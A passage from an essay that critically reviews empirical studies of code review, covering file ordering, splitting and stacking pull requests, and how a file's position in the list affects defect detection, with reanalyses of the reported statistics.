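"Arranged well" might mean that the called method comes before its callers. Each matched group then shrinks to a single part and the procedure starts again, which brings in the fourth principle.

Suppose that of three parts *a*, *b* and *c*, only *a* and *b* are related. The orders (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*, *b*) are both better than (*a*, *c*, *b*), which separates the related pair. In the gift-card change, *a* and *b* could be the gift-card and refund files, and *c* could be the settings file, which should come before or after the other two, not between them.

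The theory does not rank (*a*, *b*, *c*) above or below (*c*, *a*, *b*). The 2019 paper calls them incomparable, although they tie under the formula above. Either way, the ranking depends only on each part's neighbors, not on its distance from the top of the list. The theory therefore leaves out any tendency of reviewers to pay less attention to whatever comes last, which Fregnan and colleagues tested by moving whole files from first to last.

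### Best orders against worst orders

The theory's main prediction is that a better order never makes a review less effective or less efficient, and sometimes makes it more efficient. To test the claim about efficiency, Baum and colleagues arranged each large change in four orders: the best and worst that kept each file in one piece, and the best and worst that could mix parts of different files. Every participant reviewed both large changes, with a different one of the four orders for each.

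| Orders compared (theoretically better one first) | Participants | Median defects per hour | Mean defects per hour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, files in one piece | 18 | 8.7 and 5.5 | 9.1 and 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Best and worst, files scattered | 18 | 9.4 and 7.0 | 9.4 and 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Worst in one piece and worst scattered | 14 | 11.9 and 12.1 | 11.4 and 11.8 | 0.67 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first comparison is the most realistic, because review tools keep files in one piece, and also the most promising. One estimate of the gain is 2.7 defects an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 fewer to 5.5 more, though the data did not fully meet the model's assumptions. The difference was larger for the 11 people in this group with below-median memory scores (10.1 against 5.3, p = 0.054), as the theory predicts. In the second comparison,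 the better order had the higher median but the lower mean.

Differences between people were much larger than any effect of the order. The table has two rows for the worst order with files in one piece, and the median was 5.5 defects an hour in one group and 11.9 in the other.

Before the experiment, the researchers had estimated from a simulation that they would need at least 60 people, but only 50 finished. The simulation had also assumed that nobody would drop out and that a single analysis could cover everyone. However, 37 people quit during the large reviews, and they had done worse than the others on the small change. The groups ended up unequal in size and apparently in skill, so the researchers analyzed each comparison separately, with 18 people at most. With so few people, they could easily miss a real but modest effect.

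The paper notes that 23 of the 37 participants who gave up (62%) were looking at one of the two worst orders at the time. This gives the theory little support, because it is about what one would expect if order made no difference to who gave up. The design used those two orders more often than the good ones, and they made up 64 of the 100 large reviews that participants completed.

Participants did tend to notice the order. When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 named the one they had seen in the worse order, 13 named the other and 11 saw no difference. One described the worse-ordered version as "pure code chaos". The split was narrower when they judged how well they had understood the two changes, with 22 reporting a better understanding of the one in the better order and 18 of the other.

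The researchers formally tested the effect of order only on efficiency. They also plotted the share of defects found under each order, but the results varied so much that they saw no point in testing whether the better orders were no worse on this measure. The experiment therefore does not show whether grouping related code would help reviewers find more defects.

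## Whether splitting a large change helps reviewers

In the main experiment on splitting changes, people who received a change in two parts found no more defects than people who received it whole. Submitting smaller changes is the natural advice if reviewers miss more defects in large ones, but splitting a change leaves the same amount of code to review.

Some changes are large because they mix unrelated tasks. The gift-card developer might also correct the spelling on receipts and reformat the login page, but could submit those edits separately without affecting anything else. Researchers call such mixed changes tangled or composite. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) examined 453 changes from four open-source Java projects and found that 17% were composite. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of pull requests by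 AI coding agents combined several tasks.

Other changes are large because the task itself is large. The web shop could split its gift-card work into balances, refunds and checkout, but the refund code relies on the balance code. Splitting up dependent code like this might not help reviewers, even if separating unrelated tasks does.

### The same 100 lines as one change or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested how separating unrelated tasks in a code change affects review. The 28 volunteers were 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. The code came from JPacman, a 3,000-line arcade game in Java that Delft University of Technology uses for teaching. Participants first added three small features to the game, so they knew the code before they reviewed it.

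The change had about 100 lines in seven files and combined two tasks. One gave an enemy in the game new behavior, and the other moved a method from the individual enemy classes to their shared parent class. The researchers seeded three defects. They randomly assigned 14 people to review everything as one pull request and 14 to review it as two, one for each task, after balancing the groups for experience. Everyone could also browse the rest of the game's code.

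| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not raise the number of defects found. It also made no significant difference to review time or to how well participants understood the purpose of the change, although the questions about purpose were easy enough that both groups could answer them. Participants who reviewed two pull requests did rate the code as better structured.

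With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of splitting from 0.8 fewer defects found per person to 0.4 more, or from 26 percentage points lower to 12 higher as a share of the three defects. The data are therefore compatible with a gain of ten points, but not with one as large as the 24-point gap between the small and large jEdit changes. Only one participant found the third defect, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the other two.

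The result is compatible with the jEdit experiment because only the jEdit experiment varied how much code reviewers had to read. Its small change had 31 lines to read instead of 490, whereas both of di Biase's groups read the same 100 lines, normally in one sitting. The undivided version was also well under Cohen's limit of 200 lines and took less than 15 minutes, so splitting it probably relieved little overload. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes might give different results.

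Suppose an author divides a 490-line change into ten changes of 49 lines. If reviewers miss defects because they have to keep too much in mind at once, the division should help. If they miss defects because they are only willing to spend 25 minutes on a colleague's work, it will help only if they spend more time in total on ten requests than on one. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some reviewers the whole change and others the same lines in ten pieces, and recording the time they spend.

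The drop in false alarms is the study's main positive finding. In one of them, a reviewer of the mixed version objected that a loop never used its variable, although the variable controlled the number of repetitions and a comment in the code said so. Screen recordings showed that people with separate pull requests opened more related files, which the researchers believe made their comments more accurate. (*AtomicCommitBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can divide finished work into logical steps, cites the experiment as evidence that splitting *reduces* this search for context, which is the opposite of what it found.)

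But this finding rests on seven comments. The reported effect size is consistent with six people in the mixed group and one in the other each raising one false alarm. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for six of 14 against one of 14. The researchers also did not correct for testing several outcomes. Fewer false alarms would save authors some time, but the evidence that splitting a change reduces them is weak.

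### Dividing mixed changes automatically

Authors often don't separate their own tasks, so in 2015 two groups independently published tools that do it for them. Barnett, Bird and colleagues, in *Helping developers help themselves* (2015), developed ClusterChanges at Microsoft. Freire (2016), who rebuilt the tool for Java, describes these steps:

1. Cut the change into regions, each an unbroken run of added or modified lines within one method or type. Ignore deleted lines.
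2. Find the names that the changed files define, such as methods and variables, and the places that use them.
3. Link two regions if they are in the same method, if one defines something the other uses, or if both use something that the changed files define but the change does not edit.
4. Put all regions that are connected by links, directly or through other regions, into one group.

In Freire's example, a developer edits a class that stores people's names. The developer fixes two last-name methods that used the first name by mistake, and adds a field for the person's age with one method to read it and another to set it. The tool links the two corrected methods because both use the existing last-name field. It groups the two new methods with the age field because both use it. Nothing connects the two groups, so the reviewer gets the bug fix and the new feature separately.

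Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office. It divided 42% of them into two or more groups, not counting groups confined to one method or one region. Freire found a lower figure, 22%, for 1,000 pull requests from ten popular Java projects. The Microsoft researchers also interviewed 20 developers soon after each submitted a change. Sixteen said the groups were correct and complete, and 18 wanted to use the tool on their next changes. The interviews show that the groups made sense to developers who had written the code and already understood it. They did not test whether the groups would help reviewers find more defects.

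Tao and Kim link individual lines, including deleted ones, by three rules. Their tool groups all lines in which only the formatting changed. It traces dependencies through the program to link lines when one can affect a value computed in the other. It also links similar edits, such as new methods with similar names or the same call added to five different statements. As in ClusterChanges, connected lines form a group. For 54 of 78 composite changes (69%), the result exactly matched a division that three people, including Tao, had agreed on.

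Eighteen students then reviewed twelve changes, six arranged by file and six by group, and answered questions about them. They scored an average of 7.94 with changes arranged by file and 9.40 with changes arranged by group (p = 0.01). They also took longer with the grouped changes, an average of 40.6 minutes instead of 35.9, so their score per minute barely changed. Each student worked both ways, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. This may help explain why this study found better understanding and di Biase's did not.

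Most of the questions were about what a change did and why. Only one was directly about whether the change contained a mistake, and it concerned a change to Ant, a tool for building software. The developer had renamed a parameter but left the old name in the line that used it. Tao and Kim's tool put this mistake in a small group of its own, where a reviewer might well have noticed it. In the actual project, no test caught the mistake, and the developer fixed it in a later change. The example is encouraging, but the study did not count the defects reviewers found, and it used only changes that the tool had divided well. Those changes averaged 38 lines, so the experiment also doesn't show whether splitting helps with large ones.

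Both tools can also group code wrongly. In the gift-card change, they should keep the two files together if the refund code calls a function in the gift-card file. If the files write to the same database entry without calling each other, the tools may find no link and could separate the code that uses cents from the code that uses euros. *Atomizer* (2026), which uses language models to divide changes, points out that tools that rely on dependencies can also make the opposite error, joining edits that are connected in the code but serve different purposes.

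### Stacked changes

When the task itself is large, developers can submit stacked changes, a series of small changes that each build on the one before. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* describes a chain in which each pull request targets the branch (the separate line of development) of the one below it, so reviewers see only what that pull request adds. At the web shop, balances could be at the bottom of the stack, refunds in the middle and checkout at the top. The developer could then write the refund code while a colleague reviewed the balances.

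Linux developers sent series of dependent changes by email long before today's platforms existed, and Gerrit links dependent changes in relation chains. GitHub had no built-in equivalent in 2025, though teams could use outside tools such as Graphite. GitHub began a private preview of stacked pull requests on April 13, 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and opened the preview to the public on July 30. The feature left preview on October 6 (GitHub, *Stacked pull requests generally available*, 2026).

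In that announcement, GitHub reports that merged code increased by 9% in repositories using stacks compared with their peers. More than two-thirds of the "top" 1% of repositories (GitHub does not define "top") use stacks, and these merge pull requests 5% faster than before. Neither figure measures review quality, since a team that stopped reading carefully would also merge more code sooner. Teams that adopt a new feature early may also differ from others in other ways. In GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), published when the preview opened, the chief technology officer of TED said that stacks made reviews more accurate and faster, but gave no measurements.

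The largest study of stacks does not measure defects either. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,580 chains from 15 projects, most of them only two to four changes long. It reports that changes in a chain took a median of 2.6 times longer to merge than standalone changes of similar size. However, the smallest changes at Wikimedia merged faster in chains, and medium-sized ones at the telecommunications project ONAP took about the same time either way.

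This comparison doesn't show the downsides of splitting, because it compares a 50-line change in a chain with a 50-line change on its own. An author deciding whether to split needs to know how the whole chain compares with one large change containing the same code. Comment counts can't be used to measure defects here either. Belhouchette and colleagues write that chained changes in the OpenStack projects received more comments on specific lines, but their table shows a lower median for chained changes in all five size categories.

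### A caller reviewed apart from its function

The main objection to stacks is that a defect may lie in how two layers work together, where a reviewer of either one can't easily see it. Suppose the bottom layer of the gift-card stack adds this function:

```python
def add_credit(card, amount):
    card.balance += amount
```

The balance is in cents, as other code in the same layer makes clear. The next layer contains the refund code, which calls the function:

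```python
add_credit(order.card, order.total_in_euros)
```

Splitting a change into layers can hide a bug in how the layers fit together. Suppose the bottom layer adds a refund function that expects an amount in cents, and the next layer calls it with an amount in euros. A customer who returns a €20 purchase then receives 20 cents. The function is correct and the call looks reasonable, so a reviewer who reads only one of them can miss the bug. GitHub promotes having teammates review different layers in parallel, in which case the person who approves the call may never have read the function.

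GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that reviewing one change without the rest of its stack can reduce review quality, and presents its stack feature as a remedy. A map at the top of each pull request shows its place in the stack. The map makes a function in another pull request easier to find, but the reviewer still has to suspect a problem and open that pull request.

The jEdit experiment gives a reason to take the objection seriously. In its small change, 76% of reviewers caught the swapped arguments, and they could see both the file with the call and the file with the method's definition. If the change's author had submitted the two files as separate layers, each layer would have been smaller, but the reviewer of the call would not have seen the definition in the diff. The result therefore supports small changes that keep related code together, but it may not hold for changes that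 separate related code.

Automatic tools and stacks treat dependencies in opposite ways. ClusterChanges groups a new function with its callers because they depend on each other. GitHub's tutorial on stacks compares a good stack to a house, with the foundation first and each layer built on the one below. This encourages authors to put a function in one pull request and its callers in a later one. An author can avoid this split by adding `add_credit` in the same layer as the refund code. The layer would be a little larger, but its reviewer would see both halves of the mistake.

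Separating dependent code can also make it harder to test. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the program may not run until all the required parts are in place. For example, a reviewer might be unable to run a refund and see that the balance is wrong.

In *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks*, Sweers (2026) recommends keeping the work in one pull request of small, logical commits (the saved steps of a change) and reviewing it commit by commit. The reviewer would still see the function and the call at different times, but could check the complete diff before approving. Sweers says from experience that this works extremely well, even for large pull requests.

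## Moving a defect from the first file to the last: an experiment with 106 developers

However an author divides up a change, the reviewer still receives a list of files. Fregnan and colleagues studied how a file's position in that list affects review. They counted review comments by file position in real pull requests, then ran an experiment in which the same defect was in the first file for some reviewers and in the last file for others.

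### Fewer comments further down the list

The researchers collected 219,476 Java pull requests, only about 12% of which had comments. About 81% of the pull requests had ten files or fewer, and the researchers analysed those with two to ten files. In pull requests with five files, the first file received the most comments, and the number fell towards the fifth. Pull requests with other numbers of files showed a similar pattern.

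Comments on a pull request lead to revisions, which can attract more comments. The researchers therefore did each analysis twice, once with all the comments on a pull request and once with only those on the version first submitted. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203 for the whole review and −0.152 for the first version. Both are weak, so position is a poor guide to how many comments an individual file will get.

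A correlation this weak might come entirely from test files, which sort late and attract few comments. To allow for that, the researchers fitted a hurdle model, a two-part model for counts that are mostly zero. One part is a logistic regression for whether a file gets any comment at all. The other estimates how many comments a file gets once it has cleared that hurdle. If *p* is the probability that a file gets at least one comment, the logistic part for whole reviews is

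log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.571 − 0.343 × position + 0.007 × lines added − 0.001 × lines deleted − 0.707 × test + 1.142 × commenters

Position here is the file's place divided by the number of files, so it is 0.2 for the first of five files and 1 for the last. "Test" is 1 for a test file and 0 for any other, and "commenters" is the number of people who commented. The researchers fitted the model only to pull requests with at least three files, all Java, and dropped files with 1,000 or more added lines.

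| | Whole review | First version only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of position with number of comments | −0.203 | −0.152 |
| Position: coefficient for getting any comment | −0.343 | −0.221 |
| Position: coefficient for the number of comments | −0.187 | −0.183 |
| Test file: coefficient for getting any comment | −0.707 | −0.667 |

In a change with five files, the last file's position value is 0.8 higher than the first's, which multiplies its odds of getting any comment by e^(−0.343 × 0.8), or about 0.76. Its odds are therefore 24% lower than those of an otherwise similar first file. Having 40 fewer added lines would lower the odds by about as much, and being a test file would halve them.

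Derek Jones, who writes about the statistics of software engineering, reanalyzed the same data. Jones (2022), in *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, took pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment, and estimated that each successive file gets about 16% fewer comments than the one before. Compounded over four steps, this leaves the fifth file with half as many comments as the first. The hurdle model implies a smaller loss, at most about 35% over the same distance. Jones left the type of file out of his model, which explained 36% of the variation, and he calls it a rough guide. The 16% is therefore best read as a rough figure too. (He also counts 69% of pull requests as having no comments, where the paper's numbers give 88%. The paper leaves out comments by bots, which may explain the gap.)

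*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern, though slightly weaker, in a commercial product.

In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) traced the order of reviewers' comments in 23,241 GitHub pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them the reviewer went back up the alphabetical file list at least once. Reviewers who commented on more files were more likely to depart from the list order, but their departures were milder, so their comments still ran broadly down the list. If many reviewers skip around like this, an analysis by list position probably understates any disadvantage to a file of being read late.

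Any model of comments is limited, though, because names are not random, even among Java files that aren't tests. A project may keep its central logic in a folder called `core` and its small helpers in one called `util`, and controlling for length does not remove that difference.

### Five files and two mistakes

The researchers wrote a change that belonged to no real project, so that nobody would already know the code. It had five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, with a total of between 241 and 279 lines. They seeded one defect in each of two files.

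The *corner-case defect* is in a method that sets a customer's discount from their membership level. According to the comment above the method, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off. The code gives the discount only if the level is greater than 2 and less than 5, so customers at level 2 get no discount. A reviewer has to compare the comment with the condition to find the defect.

The *missing-break defect* is in a method that sets the cost of shipping by country. The method uses a `switch` statement, in which Java jumps to the matching case and then continues through the cases below it until it reaches a `break`. The case for the United Kingdom has no `break`, so the program correctly multiplies the British shipping cost by 1.27 but then continues into the default case and doubles it.

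The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two file orders. For 56 participants, the list began with the file containing the corner-case defect and ended with the file containing the missing-break defect. For the other 50, these two files were swapped. The two files were almost equally long (46 and 44 lines) and did not refer to each other. The researchers renamed the files for each version so that both lists were alphabetical and the order did not look odd.

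*From Code Review to Real-World Insights* (Bacchelli, 2023), a set of slides by one of the experimenters, shows in a diagram that the order of the three middle files also changed, so the second list was the first in reverse. This was a sensible choice because every file kept the same neighbors, and the researchers had tried to limit links to neighboring files.

Participants worked in a browser tool that resembled Gerrit and recorded which files were on the screen. The instructions were to review as they normally would, and did not mention defects. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and developer forums, and promised to donate five dollars to charity for each valid participant. They had first tested the task on 15 other people. Of the 106 participants whose results they analyzed, 72 described themselves as software developers, so "106 developers" is a loose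 description.

### The 64% figure

| Defect | Found it in the first file | Found it in the last file | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.346 |

When the corner-case file came first, 34 people found the defect and 22 did not, which gives odds of 1.55. When it came last, 18 found it and 32 did not, which gives odds of 0.56. The odds ratio is 2.75 for first versus last, or 0.36 for last versus first, which the paper reports as "64% lower odds". The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that controls for experience, practice, interruptions and time spent. Its coefficient for position, −0.960, corresponds to 62% lower odds, so the controls barely change the estimate.

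The probability of finding the defect fell by much less than 64%. It went from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% of the starting rate. The same result can take any of these forms:

| | Moving the file from first to last | Moving it from last to first |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of finding the defect | 64% lower | 175% higher |
| Probability of finding it | 41% lower | 69% higher |
| Percentage points | 25 lower | 25 higher |

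The paper won a distinguished paper award at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2022, and others have since cited its main number, sometimes incorrectly. Rahman and colleagues wrote in their survey paper that developers were "64% less likely" to detect a defect in the last file. If that were true, only 22% of developers, or 11 out of 50, would have found the corner-case defect there, but 18 did.

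Later in the same paper, they reversed the comparison and wrote that bugs in the first file were 64% *more* likely to be detected. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) repeat this claim in *Does Order Matter?* The figure is close to the correct one, 69%, but only by coincidence, because reversing 64% lower odds gives 175% higher odds. In his own slides, Bacchelli describes reviewers as "175% more likely" to find the bug, but a 175% increase from 36% would mean that 99% of reviewers found it.

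Percentage points are the safest of these forms for readers who want to know how many defects reviewers miss. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point loss runs from about 6 to about 43 points, so the real loss could be slight or very large.

### Does position matter only for the harder defect?

The researchers found no significant effect of position for the missing `break`. They suggest this is because a reviewer can recognize it as a pattern without understanding what the method is for. One participant reported checking every switch statement for it out of habit. Finding the corner case takes more effort because the reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that the two disagree. One participant who missed it admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. On this account, position matters for defects that require thought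 but hardly at all for those that are easy to spot. Bacchelli's slides go further and present the likelihood of finding the missing `break` as the same in both places.

The explanation is plausible, but the counts don't establish that file position affected the two defects differently. Reviewers also found the missing break more often when it was in the first file, by 9 percentage points. A significant effect for one defect and a nonsignificant effect for the other don't show that the two effects differ significantly. Fregnan and colleagues did not test that difference, so the calculation below does, using their published counts.

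The comparison uses the logarithms of the odds ratios because their standard errors are simple to calculate. Each standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/*n* over the four counts used to compute that odds ratio.

| | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Missing break | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Dividing 0.64 by 0.56 gives a *z* of about 1.15 and a p-value of about 0.25, so if position affected both defects equally, a gap at least this large would occur in about one experiment in four. This calculation treats the two results as independent, although they come from the same people. That makes little difference, because participants who found one defect were only slightly more likely to find the other. The confidence interval for the missing break runs from 10 points worse in first position to 28 points better, which includes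 the 25 points seen for the corner case.

The experiment was also too small to find a modest effect. The researchers calculated beforehand that 92 participants would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, but that seems far too few. An odds ratio of 1.5 means, for example, a rise in detection from 50% to 60%. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 390 people in each group. A nonsignificant odds ratio of 1.44 from 106 people is therefore very weak evidence that position doesn't matter.

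It is better to analyze both defects together, because each participant had one in the first file and one in the last and can serve as their own comparison, as in McNemar's test for the jEdit swaps. Of the 106 participants, 26 found both defects and 30 found neither. Of the other 50, 34 found only the defect in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.015. Participants found 57% of the defects in the first file and 40% of those in the last.

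The experiment supports a position effect of roughly 17 points, averaged over these two defects. It doesn't establish whether the effect is larger for defects that take more thought.

Jones reached much the same view using a different analysis. He fitted one model to both defects and found that placing a defect in the first file helped detection about as much as three extra years of Java experience. Which of the two defects it was made no significant difference. Because the model explained almost none of the variation in the results, he concluded that the effect of position is tiny compared with that of other factors.

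That conclusion is too harsh, I would say, for anyone but a forecaster of individual results.

Whether one person finds one defect depends mostly on that person and on luck, so a large difference between groups can still predict individual results poorly. Even the drop from 61% to 36% for the corner-case defect accounts for only about 6% of the variation in who found it. A company that merges thousands of changes a year would still care about a drop of that size.

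Each defect lies within a single file, so a reviewer doesn't have to remember the first file to see, for example, that level 2 is missing from a condition in the fifth. Reviewers who miss such a defect more often at the end of the list are probably paying less attention, getting tired or hurrying to finish. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case may put more load on working memory, but they did not measure the participants' memory. The experiment also had no delocalized defect, the kind for which the jEdit study linked memory to detection.

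### Time on screen

Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last file for 6.09 minutes, 29% less, according to the tool's records. The difference was significant overall (p = 0.002) and in each of the two groups. A different file came first in each group, so the content of the files can't easily explain the difference.

This fits the idea that attention fades, but a file can be on the screen while nobody is reading it. The first file is on the screen when the page opens, while the reviewer is still working out what the change is for and how the tool works. Writing a remark also takes time, and more people found the defect in the first file, so some of the extra minutes may be a result of finding the defect rather than a cause. Total review time was the best predictor of defects found in the jEdit experiment, but here it did not predict whether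 participants found either defect.

### What reviewers believe about position

After the review, the researchers showed participants both defects and asked whether the file's position might have affected their result. For the corner case, 77 of the 106 (72.6%) said no, as did 76.4% for the missing break. The researchers interpreted this as a mismatch between what developers believe and what influences them.

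Most of the participants who said file position had no effect may have been right. If moving the file with the corner-case defect to the top never makes anyone miss the defect, then out of 100 reviewers, about 36 would find it in either place, 39 would miss it in either place, and 25 would find it only if it came first. Position would therefore make no difference to 75% of reviewers, which is very close to the share who denied an effect. Individual answers could still be wrong, since each participant saw only one order. But even if everyone knew exactly how position had affected them, we would expect a large majority to deny any influence.

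Developers are less sure when the question is about their whole careers. Rahman and colleagues asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Of the 537 respondents who review in alphabetical order, 42 (8%) answered yes, 337 (63%) maybe and 158 (29%) no. (The paper gives 62.8% as the share for "yes" and "maybe" together, but that is "maybe" alone, and the two add up to 70.6%.) Most of the 63.9% of developers described in the survey as concerned about missing bugs therefore answered "maybe". Few developers can point to a bug they missed because of file order, which is unsurprising because reviewers rarely learn why they overlooked something.

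### One small change, and only two positions

The experiment compared only the first and last positions, so it can't show whether detection declines steadily, drops after the first file or drops only at the end. Each pattern would call for a different remedy. If only the first file benefits, for instance, rearranging the rest of the list would achieve little. A result for the fifth file is also limited evidence about the thirtieth. The researchers expected a stronger effect in longer changes, but chose five files because a longer task would have made more people give up.

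Many people gave up, and the analysis includes only 106 (28%) of the 372 who opened the study. The researchers excluded everyone who did not complete all the steps, as well as those who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The two remaining groups were similar in size and experience, so there is no sign that one order drove more people away. But the people who stayed were probably more patient than average. At work, a reviewer who loses interest halfway through the files can't just quit, but can approve the change, and the experiment may understate the effect of position on such reviewers.

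Other features may have made the effect larger than it would be in practice. The researchers kept the files mostly independent so that participants would have little reason to jump between them. In the gift-card change, a reviewer who reaches the refund code has a reason to go back to the balances. Reviewers who know a project also know which files are risky and may open those first. The results also come from one language and two defects, in code that nobody would run.

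Bagirov and colleagues repeated only the analysis of comments, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment itself. Rahman and colleagues reviewed earlier work on file position in September 2026. They cited the 2022 experiment as the evidence on defect detection and mentioned no later one. A repeat would not be hard to set up, since the researchers published their data and materials as an *Artefacts Package* (2022). However, it would need about 630 participants, six times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of confirming the gap between the two defects, even if the gap is really as wide as it appeared.

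## Bugs fixed after merging, by file position and change size

The experiment with 106 developers used five files and two planted defects, whereas project histories contain longer file lists and real defects. *Does Order Matter?*, published by Rahman and colleagues in September 2026, used these histories to look for an effect of file position on bugs fixed after merging. It covered 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files and at least one reviewer, from 182 open-source GitHub projects. Files further down the list were very slightly more likely to need a bug fix after the merge. Changes of ten files had a much lower rate of later fixes than very small or very large ones, but this difference may be an artifact of the data.

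### Five pull requests and one bug fix

For each file, the researchers listed every pull request that changed it, in order. In their example, `sampleFile.java` appears in requests 5, 10, 33, 41 and 57, and request 33 is a bug fix. They presume that the reviewers of request 10 missed a defect in the file, so they label it a latent bug there and record its position in request 10's list. If request 33 is the only bug fix of the five, the file gets these labels:

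| Request | Next request that changes the file | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, not a bug fix | clean |
| 10 | 33, a bug fix | latent bug |
| 33 | 41, not a bug fix | clean |
| 41 | 57, not a bug fix | clean |
| 57 | none | left out |

The researchers identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" and "fail", and dropped messages that also pointed to refactoring or documentation. Two experienced developers checked 384 commits and agreed with the classification for 97% and 99% of them.

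That check supports the keywords, but not the presumption that the previous reviewers missed a defect. That presumption is wrong if the defect is older than request 10, or if a developer building a new feature adds a commit called "fix failing test". The rule also has no stated time limit, so request 33 may have come a week or three years after request 10. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the label a practical proxy.

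### Files that nobody changed again

The study covers only file appearances in changes where a later pull request changed the file again. There were 756,814 of these, and in 435,087 (57.5%) the next change was a bug fix. These latent bugs affect at most about a quarter of all file appearances, since the 330,343 pull requests must contain at least 1.7 million, based on the number of changes of each size.

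Leaving out the files that nobody touched again can also distort a comparison between positions. Suppose developers return more often to files near the top of the list:

| | Near the top | Far down |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files changed again later | 600 | 400 |
| Files whose next change is a bug fix | 340 | 246 |
| Bug rate among files changed again | 56.7% | 61.5% |
| Bug rate among all files reviewed | 34.0% | 24.6% |

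The two rates in the fourth row are those Rahman and colleagues report for positions 1 and 30. The other numbers are invented, but they show that late files could have the higher rate in the study and still need fewer fixes overall.

### From position 1 to position 30

The reported rise from 56.7% to 61.5% is 4.8 percentage points over 29 places. The correlation between position and later bug fixes is about 0.02. Files with a later fix were at position 8.95 on average, and the others were at 8.58. Cohen's *d*, which divides this difference by the typical spread of positions, is 0.044; a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The researchers' Mann–Whitney test, which compares every file that had a later fix with every file that didn't, implies that the file with the fix is further down the list in 51% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

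The difference is small, but it is statistically significant in a sample of three-quarters of a million files. Rahman and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters when a tool puts files in the same order for every change in a project's history. This argument is fair if a file's position causes the difference.

But a file can stand at position 30 only in a change of at least 30 files, whereas every change has a first file. The headline comparison therefore sets files from changes of all sizes against files from very large ones. In changes with more than 20 files the overall rate is above 59%, so files at position 30 are at most two and a half points above the average for their own size group. If every file in those changes had a rate of 60%, wherever it stood, position 30 would still come out well ahead of position 1. (It is also unclear what position 30 covers. The methods section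 puts everything after the thirtieth file into one group, while the results describe positions running from 1 to 30.)

The researchers also tested relative position, which ought to make changes of different sizes easier to compare, because each has a beginning and an end. They sorted files into 20 groups by relative position and found that bug rates differed between the groups, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.062 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). This is the strongest of their position results, but the test doesn't show whether bug rates rise toward the end of the list.

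Relative position doesn't remove the influence of size either. If it means a file's place divided by the number of files, the files of a two-file change can only be at 0.5 and 1, and only a change with at least 20 files can have a file at 0.05 or less. The files of a ten-file change fall at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Since ten-file changes have an unusually low bug rate, they would lower the rate in the groups that contain those values but not in the groups between them. The 20 groups could then differ even if position had no effect.

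A trend test is meant to confirm that the rate rises steadily, but its reported statistic is above 120 million. The usual chi-square statistic for a trend cannot exceed the number of observations, here 756,814, so the reported figure is presumably an intermediate sum.

A fairer comparison would be between the first and last files in the same changes, or at least in changes of the same size, as Fregnan and colleagues did when they counted comments in five-file changes. The files would still differ in kind, because they are ordered by name. Rahman and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on program code alone, so tests and settings files written in other formats are probably not the whole explanation. The researchers did not control for how complex a file is or how often developers change it, both of which predict bugs. They also measured position only by the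 default order, which 42.4% of the reviewers in their survey said they follow.

The bug rate was significantly above 50% at every position in the list, but this does not support the researchers' conclusion that reviews fail to catch defects throughout. There is no reason to expect a rate of 50% from good reviewing, and when 57.5% of all files in a sample are labeled as buggy, nearly every position will be above half.

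### The dip at ten files

| Files in the change | Files whose next change was a bug fix |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | above 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| More than 20 | above 59% |

Rahman and colleagues explain these rates as a trade-off. Very small changes may give reviewers too little context to judge whether the code is correct, and very large ones give them too much to keep in mind, so changes in the middle do best. They warn against treating ten files as a target.

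On that explanation the rate should fall gradually toward ten files and rise gradually beyond it. The study's own chi-square statistic suggests something much narrower. This statistic adds up how far each size departs from the overall rate of 57.5%, and the total is 6,822. Each file in a group with a rate of 35.1% contributes

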